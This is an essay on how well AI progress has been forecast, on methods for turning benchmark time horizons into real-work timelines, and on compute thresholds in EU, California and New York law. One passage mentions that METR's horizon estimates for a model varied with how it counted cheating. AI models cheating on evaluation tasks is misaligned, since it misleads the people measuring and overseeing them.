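In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. In 2017 Stanford researchers reported that their program, CheXNet, had beaten the average of four radiologists at spotting pneumonia on chest X-rays. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

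Both of Hinton's deadlines have passed. In 2025, a year before the second, US hospitals still wanted more radiologists. Deena Mousa wrote in the magazine Works in Progress that diagnostic radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year and radiologists' average pay was 48% higher than in 2015. The New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic had over 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been talking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

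His prediction combined a claim about reading images with advice about staffing, but the advice doesn't follow from the claim. Radiologists in one study of three hospitals spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Their other work included talking to patients and other doctors. The programs' image-reading scores also needed to be adjusted downward for use at other hospitals. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that programs for detecting pneumonia did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals in three of five comparisons.

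Results from IBM's Watson also didn't carry over from one hospital to another. After Watson beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM promoted it as a revolution in cancer care. Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, recommended treatments for individual patients. At a hospital in Bengaluru, India, its recommendations agreed with those of a panel of doctors in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases.

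That score measured agreement with one group of doctors, not whether patients did better. In 2017 the health news site STAT reported that a Danish hospital had dropped the system after its doctors agreed with it in only about 33% of cases. By then only a few dozen hospitals had adopted it. A year later STAT reported that internal IBM documents described some of its recommendations as unsafe, and that its training had relied on a small number of invented patients. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business. IBM's promise of a "revolution" is harder to score than Hinton's forecast because it has no clear date or number, but adoption by a few dozen hospitals after several years falls well short of a revolution.

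### Two mathematics tests that fell early

Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In 2021, researchers released MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and the best model solved 6.9% of them. That year, one of the researchers, Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned experienced forecasters to predict scores on MATH and three other tests. They expected the best score on MATH to reach 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%, roughly what they had expected for 2025.

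| Test | Forecast for mid-2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

People who cite the MATH result often leave out the other three results. Scores were higher than expected on three of the four tests, but only the MATH score was a huge surprise. Progress was slower than expected on the fourth, which uses altered images to test whether a model still works when someone is trying to make it fail.

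A more recent case is FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024. The test was meant to last for years, and the best models at the time solved about 2% of it. Less than two months later, OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for its o3 model. Epoch AI found a lower score in its own tests, at most 18.7%, but that was still about nine times the earlier best.

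Many forecasters then made the opposite mistake. In May 2025, Epoch AI's analyst predicted that FrontierMath scores would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and thought even 75% wasn't unreasonable. The best score by then was 40.7%. One jump had led people to expect more soon, but on this test they came later.

### The AI Digest survey on 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people around the end of 2024 to forecast the following year. Epoch AI described the 421 participants as mostly junior people in AI who expected very fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

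The table lists the numerical questions. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, a strong human solution scores 1.

| Question | Known value at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
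| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good on the whole. Two were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. But the overall median for FrontierMath was right only because it combined two groups that were wrong in opposite directions. People who answered before OpenAI announced o3 gave a median about 30% below the final score, while those who answered afterwards gave one about 10% above it.

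Epoch AI found no clear reason why forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. It doubted that faulty problems had held scores down to about 80%, because other estimates put the benchmark's error rate at 5% to 10%. OpenAI's later audit makes this explanation more plausible. It found enough faulty problems to keep scores below the median forecast if models had solved none of them. Models did solve some, so faulty problems probably explain only part of the overestimate.

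The errors were larger on the real-world questions, and they went in both directions. Forecasters expected over three times as much public concern as there turned out to be, but only about half the revenue. Part of the revenue error arose because the survey used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of December as its starting figure. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow to 3.4 times its starting level. Applying that multiple to the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of $21.8 billion and removed about 40% of the error. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, even though the forecasters were unusually optimistic about AI.

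Some participants also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. If they had judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of these ranges would have contained it. On the five benchmarks, the share that did varied from 70% to 87% and averaged 81%. On revenue, it was only 58%. Everyone was forecasting the same revenue figure, so a single surprise could have made most of the ranges miss, and the result doesn't prove that people are generally overconfident about revenue.

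The survey also included forecasts of OpenAI's ratings of the risks from its own models. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the rating for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons would rise from medium to high, and it did. Many participants had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help. This is weak evidence by itself, because events with a 30% chance often happen, but it suggests that forecasters discounted a dangerous ability too much.

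The AI Digest is running a survey for 2026 too, which nobody can score in full until the year is over.

### AI 2027 and one forecaster's record

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within three years. The group's own assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), concludes that progress on the measurable predictions for 2025 was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, changes that the scenario fits into nine months would take about fourteen.

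The scenario's coding prediction was the least accurate. It had the top score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. By contrast, OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

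The 65% figure depends on how one combines the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which mostly grew as expected. Weighting all 15 equally gives an average of 75%, and the median is 84%. AI Futures Project prefers to average the categories, because computing power is an input and a poor measure of what models can do. That choice seems right, and it lowers the forecasters' own grade, so it isn't self-serving. The grade for time horizons is less certain. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central version of the forecasting model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve originally published, which contained an error.

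Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, made a similar mix of errors. In a review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports having been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Cotra also forecast revenue of about $17 billion, but the result was $30.5 billion.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra decided that the forecast was much too low and that 100 hours was more likely. METR's test suite had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once.

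Raising the forecast was reasonable, but the measurements don't yet show that the original was wrong. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was very wide, and its June estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were above or below 24 hours depending on how METR counted cheating. A forecast about a measurement can fail because the model performs differently than expected or because the measurement stops working, and it is hard to tell which happened here.

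### Benchmarks fast, deployment slow?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Epoch AI's analysis, holds that models become more impressive as fast as optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as pessimists predict. MATH, driverless cars, radiology and Watson all fit that pattern. Surveyed AI researchers seem to expect something similar to continue. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

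Several of the scored forecasts don't fit this pattern. SWE-bench Verified scores rose more slowly than both the survey and *AI 2027* predicted, and Cotra overestimated scores on most benchmarks. Revenue, which comes from deployment, grew faster than all three forecasts predicted. Driverless taxis reached the public about a decade before Lee expected.

The forecasts that came true late, or haven't yet, required a machine to do a person's whole job without help, such as driving while the passenger sleeps or replacing a hospital's radiologists. AI can earn revenue without doing that. For example, a programmer may pay for an agent that fails a third of the time, because someone checks its work. If this pattern holds, forecasters should discount predictions that AI will replace people much more heavily than predictions that people will use it.

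The evidence for this is weak. The replacement forecasts covered five to sixteen years and mostly concerned older kinds of AI, while the revenue forecasts covered a year or less and concerned language models. The difference in either the time span or the kind of AI could explain the results. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, because firms can buy software that they wrongly believe helps them. The developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

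People also remember the forecasts that failed badly, which creates a selection problem. Hinton's remark about radiologists is famous for being so wrong, and MATH for being such a surprise. Suppose that forecasters make a thousand predictions about deployment and benchmarks, and are too high as often as too low on both. Someone who picks out the three most over-optimistic deployment forecasts and the three most over-cautious benchmark forecasts will wrongly conclude that forecasters overestimate deployment and underestimate benchmark progress.

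The remedy is to score every forecast in a set fixed in advance. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, does this with its own predictions. Of 59 predictions from the 2018 to 2024 editions, it graded 31 as hits, 8 as partly right and 20 as misses. Its ten predictions from 2025 had a lower hit rate, with two hits, five partly right and three misses. The report grades itself, but it publishes a reason for each grade. These totals don't show whether people discount too much or too little, because a miss can be an event that came late or one the forecasters never considered.

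Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft most of their text under human direction, conclude that the field still has too few resolved forecasts to judge how well calibrated it is. Even the good sets of forecasts provide less independent evidence than their size suggests. The five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, for example, tend to rise together because the same few models set the records on all of them. One unusually good or bad year for those models would make most of the forecasts wrong in the same direction.

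## Ways to discount headline numbers in a forecast

The record of past forecasts is too limited to support a single correction for all headline numbers, so forecasters have to choose how to discount them. That choice can move a predicted date by years.

### Dividing by a constant ratio

The simplest method assumes that the longest task an agent can finish in real work is always the same fraction, 1/k, of its benchmark time horizon. If the benchmark horizon doubles every d months, agents reach any given task length in real work later than on the benchmark by

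$$\text{delay} = d \times \log_2 k$$

Here log₂ k is the number of doublings in a k-fold increase. Naam's ratio for OpenAI is 33, or about five doublings. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay is about 18 months. That doubling time is close to the 3.5 months that Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives for METR's horizons in 2025.

The delay depends on the logarithm of k, so halving k shortens it by only one doubling time, or 3.6 months. Delays from separate causes add up. If the need for reliability cuts the usable task length by a factor of five and messy instructions cut it by a further factor of eight, the delays are 8.4 and 10.8 months, or about 19 in total. Adding them works only if the factors don't overlap. Naam's ratio of 33 already compares horizons at 80% success, so applying the reliability factor to it would count the same problem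 twice.

METR points out that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. On the curve fitted to GPT-5's results, the 98% horizon is about 120 times shorter than the 50% horizon, which implies that models will reach 98% success on tasks of a given length 25 months after they reach 50%. The curve is unreliable at such high success rates, but if the 98% horizon were wrong by a factor of two, the date would move by less than four months.

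The ratio may be constant. Benjamin Todd points to METR's finding that agents improved about as fast at messier tasks as at tidier ones, which suggests that they will be able to do messy work later than tidy work, but that the gap won't widen. However, none of METR's tasks was as messy as original research, so the ratio may not hold there.

A ratio measured on one kind of work may also be wrong for another. In 2025 Epoch AI asked why models that could complete hour-long tasks with 50% reliability hadn't automated more work, given that most e-mails take less than an hour to write. It suggested that people may underuse AI. Dividing a time horizon by k can't correct for underuse, because underuse doesn't depend on task length.

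### When the gap is growing

Naam thinks the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. If the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the real-work horizon doubles every 7 months, the long-run rate in METR's data, agents at work would need about 35 months to improve 33-fold and reach today's benchmark level. After one year, the benchmark horizon would be about 100 times the real-work horizon, up from 33 times today.

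Longer tasks have longer delays. If H is today's benchmark horizon, T is the task length of interest and D is the doubling time in real work, the delay is

$$D\log_2 k + (D-d)\log_2\frac{T}{H}$$

The table starts from a benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours at 80% success, the figure that Naam's ratio implies for OpenAI. It compares the 33-fold gap with an eightfold one, the upper end of the range left after correcting for impossible tasks and using METR's direct measurements. Each entry is a number of months from now.

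| Task length | On the benchmark | Real work, k = 33, doubling every 3.6 months | k = 8, every 3.6 months | k = 33, every 7 months | k = 8, every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 hours | 0 | 18 | 11 | 35 | 21 |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 9 | 28 | 20 | 54 | 39 |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 17 | 35 | 28 | 68 | 54 |

Agents that start 33 times behind the benchmark but keep pace with it reach month-long tasks in 35 months, while agents that start only eight times behind but improve at the slower rate need 54 months. Even for 6.6-hour tasks, the slower agents would have to start less than about six times behind to get there first. Forecasters should therefore put more effort into measuring how fast the gap is growing than into working out whether it is 8 or 33 times today.

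The data on this are poor. In the rough fit to OpenAI's records, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, and at that rate a 33-fold improvement takes 25 months. The 80% horizon grew only from 13 to 16 minutes, and at that rate the same improvement would take almost ten years. But the ten-year estimate rests on a three-minute difference between two extrapolated figures, which is too small to support a forecast.

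### Adding time for each missing ability

A forecaster can also list what a model would still lack after mastering a benchmark, and estimate how long each item will take. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) drew on a timelines forecast that included this method, called "benchmarks and gaps". The first step was to estimate when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems. The next was to identify what would still separate such a model from a superhuman coder, an AI that could do an AI company's programming better than its best engineers.

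The gaps included handling longer projects, working in large and complicated codebases, working without a score to show whether a change had helped, managing several related projects at once, and working fast enough at an acceptable cost. The forecasters estimated how many months each gap would take to close and added them up. They also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up its own development, which shortened the total.

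This method lets critics dispute each item separately. But overlooking a gap makes the forecast too early, and adding up the time needed to close each gap makes it too late if companies can close several at once.

Adding up the most likely values, or even the medians, also gives too early a date, because delays can run much further over an estimate than under it. Suppose there are three independent gaps, each with a median of 6 months and an 80% range of 2 to 18. The medians add up to 18 months, but the median of the total is roughly 22. A forecast's most likely year can also be earlier than its median, which the scenario's readers could easily miss. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

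In the best-known criticism, published in June 2025, the blogger titotal argued that the forecast looked more rigorous than it was, because guesses with little data behind them determined the result, and that the assumed speed-ups from AI fitted poorly with past progress. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project accepted some of the points and revised the model, but defended making the forecast, arguing that people who plan without a model still rely on guesses.

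The group's next model seemed to show that the critic was right about speed-ups. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicted that coding would be fully automated about three to five years later than before, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. But by November 2026, the group thought AI was speeding up research at one company more than the original scenario had assumed.

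### Looking for faster research inside a laboratory

A forecaster who wants to predict when AI will take over AI research can skip time horizons measured on benchmarks and look for signs that research is already getting faster. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved in this direction in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026). They wrote that it was unclear what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They estimated how quickly uplift minus one doubles, then extended that trend to the level expected of a fully automated coder.

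Subtracting one from the reported uplift makes the method sensitive to exaggerated self-reports. If engineers overestimate their speed by a factor of 1.5, as the developers in METR's first trial did, a reported uplift of 1.8 is really 1.2. The forecast then extrapolates from 0.8 when it should extrapolate from 0.2, which makes it two doublings too early.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) relies mainly on METR's assessment that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, the update concludes that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. This is a bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on computing power and on how long experiments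 take.

They then used several methods to forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher". This is roughly the point when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the best human team without AI.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", roughly its judgment about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
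| Extending staff members' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | July or December 2027 |
| The group's own model, using only the simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All of them now think this point will probably come in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

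The agreement between the methods means less than it seems to, because most of them draw on the same evidence from one company. The February date is also questionable, because less than three months earlier even the group's most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up of this size less than a 4% chance. The date therefore comes from unusual runs of a model that had just been badly wrong, and the group hasn't established why. Adding an estimate of a 1.2-fold speed-up in May gives a later date.

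The 1.7 is also uncertain. Even if the 80% share is right, applying it to METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.2 to 2.6. Google found no significant acceleration of its own research. The evidence from Anthropic is a good reason to expect automated research sooner than previously thought, but it is too narrow to support forecasting a particular year.

### Asking raters to allow for practical constraints

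Forecasters often have no performance data for work outside AI companies and have to use judgment. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) measures how much such judgments change when the rater considers practical obstacles. The raters were three language models, not human experts.

Each of 19,281 tasks from O\*NET was split into about five subtasks. For each subtask, the models estimated how much time AI could save, whether AI could complete it alone to a professional standard, and whether people would keep an advantage. The models answered the first two questions twice, once for the technology alone and once allowing for cost, regulation and how ready a typical employer was. The final score, from 0 to 100, averages the three answers.

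| Stage of AI | Technology alone | With constraints | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before generative AI | 16.1 | 11.0 | 68% |
| Chatbots | 36.1 | 25.5 | 71% |
| Reasoning models | 46.6 | 35.0 | 75% |
| Agents | 55.4 | 43.6 | 79% |

Constraints lowered the score for agents by 11.8 points, or 21%. The models answered two of the three questions both with and without constraints, and their scores on those two fell by nearly 18 points on average. The overall drop is smaller because the score also includes the third answer, which is the same in both versions.

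The two versions rank tasks in nearly the same order, with a correlation above 0.96 at every stage, so a forecaster who wants to know which tasks AI will affect most can use either one. The ratings also have some outside support, because occupations whose scores have risen more since before generative AI tend to have more workers who report using it (a correlation of 0.71).

The scores are much less trustworthy than the ranking. With constraints included, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave agents an average of 47.1, while DeepSeek V4 Flash, which Dominski and colleagues tested but left out of the final score, gave 27.3. When Claude judged each task as a whole instead of by subtask, its average fell to 32.6. Both differences are larger than the 11.8 points attributed to practical constraints, so 21% shouldn't be used as a general discount. The raters may also misjudge the constraints themselves, and they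 could agree on the ranking while all making the same error.

### Scales without equal units

All these methods need a measure of how much AI has improved. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no available measure has equal units. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but a ten-point gain on a benchmark might be a trivial improvement at one level and a huge one at another. Someone who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but it would be absurd to say they are 50% better.

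The ECI doesn't solve this, because its units depend on an assumed curve for converting scores into ability. On that curve, two models that score 27% and 50% on a typical benchmark are one unit apart, and two that score 27% and 88% are three units apart. Other curves fit the data about as well but space the models differently.

Time horizons have a natural unit, but Lewis doubts that ability is proportional to them. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was more than twice as long as Claude Opus 4.5's. If ability were proportional to the horizon, that upgrade would have added more ability than all previous AI progress combined. The share of METR's tasks that models complete has risen much more steadily, by about six percentage points for each doubling of the horizon. The same test results can therefore look like steady or explosive progress, depending on which measure a chart shows.

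The objection weakens some methods more than others. Claiming that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, or extending "research taste" in a straight line, requires a scale with equal units. The delay formula only needs the dates on which benchmark and field results reach the same task length, and stretching the scale wouldn't change those dates. But forecasting the dates requires assuming that both horizons will keep doubling at a steady rate, which past data can't guarantee.

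Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by measuring past delays directly. METR gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 137 minutes in August 2025. Agents reached 133 minutes in October 2026, about 14 months later, according to the rough fit to OpenAI's records. The fit gives 51 minutes for March 2026, about a year after METR first reported a horizon of roughly an hour. These delays of 12 to 14 months don't depend on the ECI or on an assumed doubling time, but they are still rough because METR and OpenAI may time human work differently and the fit uses only two groups of tasks.

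Lewis also questions the evidence from the ECI and METR's horizons that progress accelerated in 2024. Testers began using many more reasoning tests around the time that reasoning models arrived. The newer benchmarks also separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones, so both measures might show an acceleration even if the underlying rate of progress didn't change. Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive. If it is right, the two measures share a bias and can't corroborate each other.

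### A thin and inconsistent record

The data behind these trends also come from surprisingly few sources. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from public records but concluded that the records couldn't support such forecasts without strong assumptions. Costa instead audited the records, collecting data on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026.

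Only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of training compute and a 50% time horizon from METR. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate but no METR horizon, while 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one released in 2026, had no compute estimate. A forecaster who wants to predict time horizons from training compute therefore has almost no data for the newest commercial models.

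METR's current time-horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73%. Those 52 results share tasks and methods, so a flaw in METR's procedure could affect them all. Costa chose many of the systems because they help link compute to capability, so METR's share would probably be lower in a broader sample. But forecasters use much the same data and have few other long-running measurements to check METR's against.

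Tests also change over time. Across the seven systems with horizons from both the old and new versions of METR's suite, a doubling on the old version corresponds to an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. Anyone who combined old and new results without adjustment could mistake some of the difference between versions for faster progress. A doubling time of 3.6 months on the new scale would be about 4.3 months on the old one.

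Seven systems are too few to estimate this adjustment well. The 95% interval runs from almost no stretching to nearly twice as much. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% change in scale would require testing about 31 systems on both versions.

Costa recommends that forecasters state the exact target, the version of the test, and the model's tools and budget, then check their method against past data. A forecaster who bases a discount on Naam's ratio of 33 would need to specify 80% success, OpenAI's internal tasks, and a benchmark horizon estimated from the ECI. Without those details, someone could easily apply the ratio to a 50% horizon or to a different kind of work.

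### Old discounts and new models

A discount measured on one model can be wrong for the next. On the MRCR retrieval test, GPT-5.4 could use only 6% of its context window. A forecaster who applied that percentage to GPT-6 Astra would have expected about 60,000 usable tokens, but it could use nearly a million.

A delay stated in months can go out of date even if the ratio behind it stays the same, because the delay also depends on the doubling time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's horizons at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A constant 33-fold gap means a delay of 35 months if the doubling time is 210 days and 22 months if it is 135 days.

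Expert judgments go out of date too. Within two months, Cotra abandoned the January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon, even though it already allowed for faster progress than the long-run trend. Redwood Research reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 beat its author's expectations, and that Claude Opus 4.6 then beat the revised ones. These surprises involved software tasks that are easy to check, so they are a poor reason to shrink the discount for messier work by the same amount.

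The AI Futures Project has repeatedly revised its discounts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. One change lowered the 80% horizon required of such a system from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

Using data to July, AI Futures Project also provisionally raised its estimate of AI progress from 65% to about 75% of the pace in its *AI 2027* scenario. At that pace, events that the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would happen around the end of 2028 instead of in mid-2029.

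Some research still relies on much older assessments. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) examines the most cited estimates of how far AI could affect each occupation, which researchers led by a team at OpenAI first released in 2023. Based on what models could do that year, the researchers counted a task as exposed if a language model would at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. A forecaster who discounts those scores further today would be discounting the abilities of models more than three years old.

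The safest practice is to record the model and date with every discount and to repeat the measurement on the same sample of work when a new model appears. Until that is done, a forecaster can use a range, with the old discount at one end and no discount at the other. For GPT-5.4's successor, the range would have been about 60,000 to a million tokens. It would have included the correct figure but been too wide to help much with planning.

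## Compute thresholds in law

A law on advanced AI has to make clear which models it covers, preferably before developers build them. Nobody can test a model before it exists, but its developer knows roughly how much computing power is set aside for training. The European Union, California and New York have therefore adopted *compute thresholds*, amounts of training compute above which a developer has extra legal duties.

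Training compute is also fairly easy to estimate. For many language models it is approximately

$$C \approx 6PD$$

where $C$ is the number of operations in FLOP, $P$ is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and $D$ is the number of tokens the model trains on. In its guidelines for developers, the European Commission (2025) gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which works out at about $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. This one number reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data, so lawmakers don't need a separate limit for each.

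Because compute is only an input, the guidelines also consider what a model can do. They generally treat a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model trained with ten times that much compute still falls outside the category if it can only transcribe speech.

### The rules in the EU, California and New York

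The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. A model is in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP has these capabilities. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still gives this threshold.

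A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. To rebut the presumption, the developer can argue in the notification that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The burden of proof is on the developer, who should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. The Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. This process gives developers a reason to test their models badly, because a low score caused by weak elicitation would help their case.

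The main change in 2026 was to enforcement. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission gained powers on 2 August to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Developers must publish basic information about a frontier model when they release it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments.

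New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word.

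| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | $10^{25}$ | $10^{26}$ | $10^{26}$ |
| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Can a developer rebut it? | Yes | No | No |
| Can the rules cover a model below it? | Yes, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent | No | No |
| Review of the threshold | Commission must amend it when necessary | Yearly recommendations, the first due by 1 January 2027 | Yearly report from 2028, with any recommended changes |

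EU law classifies models by what they can do and uses compute only as evidence of that. The two states use compute itself as the test, so proving that a model above the threshold is weak does not change how the law treats it.

### Operations on paper and operations performed

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips, each rated at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so on paper the chips could perform

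$$100{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 7{,}776{,}000 \approx 7.8 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}$$

Chips run below their rated speed because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. The share of the rated speed they achieve is called *utilisation*. At 40% utilisation, the run would perform about $3.1 \times 10^{26}$ operations.

The EU counts the operations the chips actually perform, which is the lower figure. The European Commission tells developers to calculate it by multiplying the number of chips, the time in seconds, the rated speed and the utilisation. California and New York give no formula, but their definitions refer to the operations used to train the model, which most naturally means those the chips performed.

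This run is above all three thresholds on either count, but the difference can matter for shorter runs. In 20 days, the same chips could perform $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ operations at their advertised speed but only $6.9 \times 10^{25}$ at 40% utilisation, which is below the two states' threshold. Even at 40% utilisation, they would pass the EU's threshold in less than three days.

Rated speed makes more sense for rules about data centres, because nobody knows in advance how efficiently customers will use the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes one such rule, from a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked. The rule covered data centres with fast networking and a capacity above $10^{20}$ operations per second. That threshold equals the rated capacity of the 100,000 chips in the example.

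Compute is less certain than these calculations suggest. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so a developer that reports $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP might have used $1.04 \times 10^{25}$, just over the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that neither the EU nor the US has an independent technical way to check that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every training run. Outsiders can't check either. Costa's audit found no public compute estimate for any closed model released in 2026.

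### What separates compute from ability

Better algorithms and data let a developer train a more capable model with the same number of operations. A count of operations doesn't measure these improvements, so two models trained a few years apart with equal compute can differ greatly in capability.

Reinforcement learning counts towards the thresholds. California's law names it, and the EU counts all computing that directly changes a model's parameters. A model initially trained with $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations would cross California's threshold if its developer later used another $2 \times 10^{25}$ for reinforcement learning. But the rules give operations at both stages the same weight, even if those used for reinforcement learning add far more to the model's ability at, say, programming.

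*Distillation* trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which passes on some of the larger model's ability with much less computing. The EU doesn't count the computing that trained the larger model toward the small model's total, but it does count the computing used to generate training data that isn't public, including data the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the computing for all 100 counts.

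Suppose a model with 30 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, and a larger model with a trillion parameters wrote one trillion of those tokens. The training takes $6PD$, or $1.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Writing a token takes about a third as much computing as training on it, or $2P$, so the larger model used $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to write its share. The total of $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP is well below the EU's threshold, and it is the same however much computing went into training the larger model.

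New York's original act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own computing cost more than $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The 2026 amendments removed this clause, which brought the act into line with California's law but left none of the three laws with a provision written for small models that inherit a large model's abilities.

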